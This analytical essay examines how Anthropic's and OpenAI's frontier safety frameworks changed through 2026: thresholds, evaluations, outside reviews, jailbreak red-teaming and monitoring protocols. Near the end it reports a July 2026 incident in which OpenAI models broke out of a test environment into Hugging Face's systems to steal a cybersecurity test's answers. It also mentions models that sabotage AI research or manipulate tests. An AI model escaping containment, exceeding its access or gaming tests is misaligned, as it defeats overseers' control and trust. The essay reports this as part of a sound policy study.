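Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, still linked to version 3.4 as the policy in force on November 12, 2026.

### The sixfold buffer

Version 1.0 committed Anthropic to repeating its evaluations every three months, or sooner if a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) had grown fourfold. Each evaluation also needed a sixfold buffer, so it had to flag a model with one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. The effective compute of a model just below that threshold could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be only two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

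This works only if testers know how a model's abilities will grow with scale. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks in a biology test. To confirm the buffer, testers would have to predict how it would score if trained with six times the effective compute, and know which score marks a dangerous model.

Anthropic could not make such predictions with confidence. Its page of policy updates includes a list of its own lapses from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). In one area, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the buffer and had relied on "rough predictions". It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic elicitation techniques out of others. The company judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe.

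Version 2.0, released with that list, dropped the buffer. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic would instead make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It would put as much effort into drawing out dangerous abilities as attackers might, and estimate informally how further progress would change the results.

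This is the change to the policy that weak measurement best explains. Anthropic had promised a number that it could not verify, and it openly removed that number. It also gained discretion, because an overall judgment leaves more room for argument than a test fixed in advance, which a model can plainly fail. The company's board no longer had to approve the tests beforehand.

The two updates in spring 2025 removed duties shortly before they would have mattered. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise on March 31, saying that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. On May 14 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to protect against. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders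 and any insider working for a state. Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time later that month.

Anthropic argued for the second change on the grounds that a biological attack becomes more likely when many people have access to a model without safeguards, and that they are more likely to get that access by bypassing the safeguards than through a theft by one of a few employees. This is plausible for biological weapons, but Anthropic changed the standard only days before it had to meet it. It did not mention in the changelog whether it could have met the old standard.

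### Biological weapons: safeguards without a finding

The policy's first biological threshold, as currently worded, covers AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. In May 2025 Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the model lacked this ability, although it had not found that the model had it. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

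This was precautionary activation, and Anthropic kept its promise. Explaining version 3.0 the following February, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards by itself and at reasonable cost. Treating a doubtful case as a positive one meant building some filters and tightening security, whereas the EPA had avoided listing air pollutants partly because a listing might close an industry.

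Precaution did less for Anthropic's other aim of persuading governments and competitors to act when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A company's announcement that it cannot rule out a risk is a poor basis for asking others to accept burdensome rules.

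Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence. It does not name the trial, but the description fits *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which appeared six days before version 3.0. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use.

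The main measure was whether a participant could grow cells, assemble DNA, and produce a type of virus commonly used in gene therapy. Together, these three tasks imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

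Only the last of these differences is statistically significant, and it excludes people who dropped out. There were other signs of a modest benefit. The group with AI models successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated the improvement at about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

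The trial was too small for such hard tasks. If AI models had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more than half the time. Detecting a doubling four times out of five would have required roughly 250 people in each group. Even a trial that large might not have settled whether the models had reached the threshold, because the threshold gives no figure for how much help is significant. A 1.4-fold improvement is small for one student but might matter across thousands of attempts.

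The results also became dated quickly. Participants finished in August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which nobody in the trial had used.

Computer-based tests gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on one virology test from 5% to 28%. Laboratory work requires manual skill and correct materials as well as correct answers. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, and both of their groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. A company might have concluded from the computer tests alone that its model had crossed the threshold, or from the laboratory trial that it had not.

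### Version 3.0 and the conditional pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public promise not to train or deploy a model able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise applied regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026.

Since then the policy has had two lists of safeguards for each threshold. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its biological safeguards at least as strong as they are now. The other contains Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

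An appendix sets out when Anthropic still promises to delay. Both cases concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
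- **Everyone else is careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, doubt about what a model could do led to stronger safeguards, but under the appendix, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it is unsure what competitors are doing. It will often be unsure because rival laboratories keep their plans secret, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. It remains free to pause for other reasons and says it would strongly consider doing so.

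Version 3.4 also contains the phrase "cannot make guarantees", or something close to it, in three places. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on basic biological weapons but cannot guarantee this because attackers adapt. It also expects to keep meeting its recommendations on sabotage by misaligned models but cannot guarantee this because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. For AI that can automate research, it cannot "unilaterally" guarantee any level of safety. In the first two cases, Anthropic is frank about the limits of evidence, and no developer could honestly promise more. In the third, the limit comes from acting alone, so better tests would not remove it.

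Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the rewrite of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, published a personal defence of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the day it took effect. Karnofsky expected some readers to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

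That reply is accurate, but anyone who gives it also concedes that readers could easily take the promise as binding. The opening of version 2.2 stated the promise without any condition. People who relied on that sentence when deciding whether to trust the company had some reason to feel misled, even though the exception appeared later in the document.

GovAI's assessment of version 3.0 was mixed, which seems fair. Anthropic gave up its strongest promise but committed to explaining itself in much more detail.

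### Strong arguments and who judges them

In its industry recommendations, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that a danger is under control. For basic biological weapons, developers must show that using or stealing a model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For misaligned models, they must show that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic does not specify a failure rate, confidence level or test, but it suggests what the argument will probably need, such as evidence that users cannot easily get around the safeguards.

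This suits a field whose tests go out of date within months, but it also makes the standard only as demanding as whoever applies it. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks that independent bodies, ideally with government authority, should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

For now, Anthropic makes its case in a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers the company considered, the evidence about its models, its safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains. The company must explain whether the benefits justify that risk and report cases where it departed from practices it described earlier. If it thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' models pose that risk anyway, it must compare itself with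 those developers and describe what it did to warn the public.

| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the risk assessment is adequate, and whether to go ahead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy |
| The same, when the case relies heavily on the risk that competitors already pose | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve |
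| Which outsiders review a report | Anthropic chooses, and the Trust approves |
| Whether to change the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust |

The Trust is a separate body that helps oversee the company. The founders and employees can together overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Version 3.4 requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers would need to judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report and publish their comments, including on whether the redactions were justified, but they cannot stop a release.

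Outside reviews began before the policy required them, and their terms varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They call the review "relatively lightweight" because they had seen only Anthropic's internal report and could not check the evidence behind it.

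The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but Anthropic addresses those duties in a separate document, so changing the policy does not necessarily change what a court could enforce.

### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic worries about models that can do AI research because they could speed up every other danger. The company has found the threshold for this capability the hardest to define.

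| Version | What counted |
| --- | --- |
| 2.0 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0 | Squeezing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| 3.1 | Doubling the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve |
| 3.4 | The same doubling, but only if the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration |

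Version 1.0 had a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help, but no research threshold. Anthropic tested for the survival and copying abilities with placeholder tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In 2024 the company decided that these abilities would no longer require ASL-3 safeguards and would instead prompt further testing.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the two research levels, the ability to fully automate entry-level research. It added that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. METR (2026) reviewed the report for Opus 4.6 and thought it generally represented the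 evidence clearly.

METR was more critical of the first Risk Report, which Anthropic published with version 3.0. The company's tests of research ability had become too easy for the models, so its conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if all 16 had agreed, up to about 17% of similar colleagues could still disagree under the zero-failure bound. In a review dated May 8, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing that people's answers to such surveys tend to be badly calibrated. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it.

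The definition in version 3.4 covers that possibility. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes "or expects" progress at twice its normal rate, plausibly because of AI. The progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

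Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling what each researcher gets done. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods each contribute a threefold gain in a year, or ninefold together. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still contributes only threefold, better methods have to contribute 27-fold, which is three years' worth at the old pace. Cotra (2026) adds, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that new methods come from experiments as well as from people's work. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, tripling the pace at which methods improve takes about nine times as much work.

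The wording of version 3.0 could have meant either kind of doubling, and version 3.1 specified the more demanding one. Anthropic called this a clarification that didn't significantly change the substance. But according to Cotra, its staff say informally that AI already speeds up their work about twelvefold. Such estimates are unreliable, for the reasons METR gave in May, but even if the true figure is much lower, productivity would have doubled well before now. Specifying the more demanding kind may therefore have moved the threshold by many months.

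### METR and the factor of two

Outside tests were also becoming less able to set an upper limit on what a model could do. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from these tests alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes chose poor measures of success. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR found such abilities harder to measure even in publicly available models.

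In its August Risk Report, which covered its models as of July 15, Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research but not yet by a factor of two. METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

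METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one figure in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

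METR's criticism seems right. No one can measure the speed of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so "not yet by a factor of 2" suggested a clearer answer than the company had. A reader of the public report would not have known that Anthropic thought the opposite answer plausible.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but with wide uncertainty. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the speed-up. A twofold threshold falls well inside that range. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already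 crossed the threshold.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if the danger is a race between developers, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence supports more than one interpretation.

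### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its prospectus had to warn investors about risks. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant passage. On October 26 the company wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 2 it admitted that it had missed such an acceleration in the past, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, basing the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on evidence from current models.

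The day before, the company had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. This rule makes sense because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows it, so a company that waits for the benchmark will always act late. However, outsiders can't examine a company's expectations the way they can examine data. Anthropic withheld its forecasts, among other material, from METR's public assessment, and the prospectus does not identify the future models or give the size of the expected acceleration.

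At this threshold, version 3.4 commits Anthropic to a list of work:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for signs of misconduct by people or models
- systematic checks of how its models behave, including the methods for auditing them
- in-house testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay people to find such flaws
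- Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one outside review

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal for in-house testing on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic compared an automated system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological safeguards between April and September. A company can check whether it has met a goal like this, but an automated system beating several hundred bounty hunters does not show that the safeguards would stop a government.

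The announcement did not trigger a pause. The appendix would require a delay only if Anthropic clearly led the field, or if all of its closest competitors could show that they had contained the risk. The announcement may also not have made an outside review compulsory, because the policy's detailed rules on reviews apply to reports on "highly capable" models, and Anthropic had just judged that its newest released model was not one. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

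The policy's recommendations for the industry are far more demanding here. By then, AI systems might be producing much of the research behind a company's safety case and might be able to falsify it, so Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for any argument that such systems are safe. It does not promise to meet those standards on its own. In October it also announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

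### Why Anthropic gave up the old promise

Anthropic attributed version 3.0 to a combination of ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level safeguards that a company could hardly achieve alone. In the policy itself, it also cited competitors who would not pause.

Weak measurement cannot fully explain the change. If it had been the main problem, Anthropic could have accepted weaker evidence and kept its promise to stop, as it did when it dropped the buffer in 2024. The "strong argument" in version 3.0 is not obviously easier to make than the affirmative case that version 2.0 required, but Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it cannot make one.

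Uncertain test results were a bigger problem when the safeguards they triggered were demanding. A developer that must assume a model has every ability it can't rule out will need the next level of safeguards sooner, perhaps years before any model is dangerous. Anthropic could manage this at ASL-3. For the levels above, it cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Uncertain tests could therefore have forced the company to stop over an unconfirmed danger, with no safeguard it could build that would let it start again. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

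Anthropic could still have kept the promise, since a company can always stop. It argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, but it was a forecast, and the company acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen". According to Karnofsky, the policy already allowed for that situation, so Anthropic could have kept the promise until a competitor forced it to choose. It preferred to change the promise before its models reached the higher levels, which at least meant it wasn't rewriting the rule just as the rule began to apply.

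Karnofsky also describes pressure to declare thresholds uncrossed, which resembles the EPA's reluctance to list air pollutants. If that pressure distorted Anthropic's judgments, removing the automatic pause should have made them more candid. Nine months after removing it, the company announced, on expectation alone, that it had met its most worrying threshold. The timing fits, but the models had also improved a great deal. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose this, because investors can sue over misleading statements. In August, after the pause was removed, the public Risk Report still leaned further towards "not crossed" than the private one.

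Commercial interest could also explain the change, though Anthropic does not give it as a reason. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A promise to pause at that point would have been hard to explain to investors. But version 3.0 came eight months before the prospectus, and a company that cared only about safety might have made the same change for the reasons Anthropic gave. A unilateral pause would reduce both Anthropic's revenue and its influence over how others build AI, so its conduct so far fits either motive. The two motives would conflict if its competitors proved that they had contained the risk from their most capable models and Anthropic could not yet do the same. The appendix would then require Anthropic to delay, whatever the effect on its revenue.

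## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks

Besides making its own promise to pause, Anthropic joined a collective promise in May 2024, when 16 companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit in Seoul. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless it took steps to reduce it. The strongest commitment, quoted in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), was that in the most extreme circumstances a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if those steps could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

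That promise requires little evidence, though it sounds as strict as Anthropic's old one. Each company chooses its own thresholds and assesses for itself whether the risk stays below them. The commitments set no confidence level, so a company that thinks its safeguards are 70% likely to be good enough can't tell from the text whether it may go ahead. No outside body can overrule the company. How much the promise requires therefore depends on what each company wrote in its framework.

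### From risk scores to "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework five months before the Seoul summit. Under that version, the company scored each model as low, medium, high or critical on cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Testers scored the model before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if every score after safeguards was high or below.

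The rule was simple, but the second score was a poor measure of safety. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions about weapons, and only 2% after OpenAI trains it to refuse them. The model still has the knowledge, and anyone who finds a way around the refusals can get it. In the changelog of the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gave up the "flawed approach" of repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model.

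| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What OpenAI rates | The risk left after safeguards | The model's ability, then the safeguards separately |
| Condition for release | A score of medium or below | At High ability, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | A score of high or below | At Critical ability, the same standard during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards |
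| If a rival releases a dangerous model | No special rule | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of threat of such harm. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI now handles persuasion outside the framework.

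OpenAI suggests several kinds of evidence that safeguards work, such as how much effort red-teamers need to break them and how many attacks the monitors catch, but it doesn't set a pass mark for any of them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes this approach as "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimizing risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, calls the new structure more sensible but objects that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Both descriptions seem fair, because the evidence OpenAI now collects is more relevant than a repeated test score, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of it is enough.

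OpenAI's management decides whether to go ahead. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can act without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

The clause about rivals lets OpenAI relax its own requirements when another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

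Those conditions are reasonable for one company but weaker if every developer uses them. Suppose a careless release creates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could add 0.05 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. OpenAI might well call that increase negligible, but if ten developers reasoned the same way, together they would raise the risk from 1% to 1.5%.

OpenAI might not need the clause to lower its standards. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's release could therefore help the same safeguards qualify as sufficient, without OpenAI publicly acknowledging the change.

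### High capability without proof

OpenAI first applied its High safeguards in biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. It first applied them in cybersecurity in February 2026, to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In both cases OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the system had reached the High threshold, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the same reason.

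The biology threshold is meaningful help for novices in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The automated tests measure something easier, which is how well a model answers questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports mixed results:

- On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, every model in the comparison beat the median expert's 22.1%.
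- On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, every model fell short of the median expert's 42%.

A company looking for a reason to drop the safeguards could have cited the second result, but OpenAI kept them.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI used three tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all of them.

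| Ability | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| Working consistently | 34 tasks based on real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Carrying out a whole attack | 15 simulated networks | 53% | 80% |

The model passed a simulated network if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of passing, so a pass does not show that the model is reliable. This scoring suits a test meant to rule out an ability, because it catches abilities that show up only occasionally. But a model that fails all 16 attempts could have a success rate of up to 17% by the zero-failure bound.

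OpenAI treats passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High ability. The simulated networks were tidier than real ones and had no active defenders. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, gave it another set of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and it solved none of them. On this evidence, "cannot rule out" was an accurate description. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling the model the company's first that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

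The same system card shows what OpenAI accepted as sufficient protection. An automated monitor checks requests and answers for dangerous content. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 78% of dangerous requests and 89% of dangerous answers. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards that work on many different requests) and found six. The UK's AISI found another in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, that jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests.

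OpenAI still judged that it had sufficiently minimized the risk. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that its monitoring could catch people who used them, and that it could quickly fix the ones it learned about. This reasoning suits layered defences, since an attacker has to get past all of them. But the claim that jailbreaks would be hard to find is the weakest part of the argument, given how quickly AISI succeeded. Without a pass mark, it is hard to know what test result would have stopped the release.

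### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

High cybersecurity ability was supposed to trigger protection against more than misuse by outsiders, because a model that can break into computer systems might also escape its developer's controls. Days after the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put the required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in place. OpenAI denied the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The case could have become the first test of SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

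OpenAI answered that a model needed these safeguards only if it combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had admitted in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and explained what it had meant. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

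The Preparedness Framework gives OpenAI some support. One column of a table describes the danger from High cybersecurity ability and mentions long-range autonomy as something that makes the danger worse. But the next column, which lists what OpenAI must do, requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" without mentioning autonomy. A reader looking up the requirement would naturally conclude that it applied to every model at High.

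The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because an appendix says that one way to meet the requirement is to establish that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. A model without that ability could therefore go ahead under either reading. The readings differ when nobody knows whether the model has the ability. If the tests leave a 30% chance that a model has long-range autonomy, OpenAI needs other safeguards under the plain reading because it has not established that the ability is absent, but it needs none under its own reading because it has not found the ability.

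That difference mattered because OpenAI couldn't measure long-range autonomy well. It admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for it and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks that a model performs by typing commands. Its expert staff, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed that the model had not shown the ability. The other evidence in the system card was mixed:

- Irregular found that the model often gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to.
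- A US government testing centre saw it make progress on hard tasks over tens of hours.
- OpenAI itself thought that the simulated attacks suggested better "long-horizon autonomy".
- Apollo Research found it better at sabotaging AI research than any model it had tested before, though in short tasks where testers had told it to do so.

GPT-5.3-Codex may well have lacked long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had not shown this to the standard it used elsewhere in the same document. OpenAI applied stronger safeguards because it was unsure about the model's cybersecurity ability, yet it did not require any for autonomy, where it was also unsure. OpenAI also conceded that its internal monitoring would not have been adequate for the formal report that autonomy safeguards require, because the monitoring checked the model's actions only afterwards.

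This looks like quiet reinterpretation, much like the FDA's treatment of "no residue", even though OpenAI disclosed it in a note. OpenAI may have intended the narrower rule from the start, as it claims, but it announced that reading in the document accompanying the launch of the first model to which the stricter rule would have applied. It could have amended the framework before the release, as the Midas Project argued it should have.

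Weak measurement made the narrower reading more useful, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed it. The previous November, OpenAI had predicted in its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that models would reach High cybersecurity ability in the near future. Building the missing protection was mostly an engineering task that required time and computing power, and OpenAI was competing hard in AI coding.

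California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There was still no public finding for either side when Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. Future legal disputes may therefore depend more on that document, although OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

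### Astra and the Critical threshold

Nolan had returned to the subject because of a much more serious event. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI later said that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would probably have prevented the breach. This shows that protecting the public from a model is not enough if the company runs the model internally with less protection. It does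 not prove that the Midas Project had been right about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a different and weaker model.

Several critics thought the escaped models had already reached the Critical level. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the breach met a plain reading of the standard, but he acknowledged that it was unclear whether the flaws had been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether the models met the standard.

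On August 7 OpenAI applied precaution at the Critical level, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development that had not taken part in the breach. By September 1 it had evidence of that ability. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI designated it the company's first Critical model and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

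The framework had called for a halt to further development until OpenAI specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. What happened was slower development rather than a full halt:

1. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.
2. From August 7 it paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, while other work continued.
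3. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28, but carried on with smaller ones.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. If an alert suggested a serious breach, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

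OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18 it was still planning the revision, and its September announcement used the 2025 wording of the threshold. The company could argue that the new controls amounted to the standard it had promised to specify. It described them on August 7 and in more detail on August 18, before declaring them sufficient in September. But in neither description did it say what results the controls had to achieve to be sufficient for a Critical model. The promise did affect OpenAI's behaviour, but less than the word "halt" suggests.

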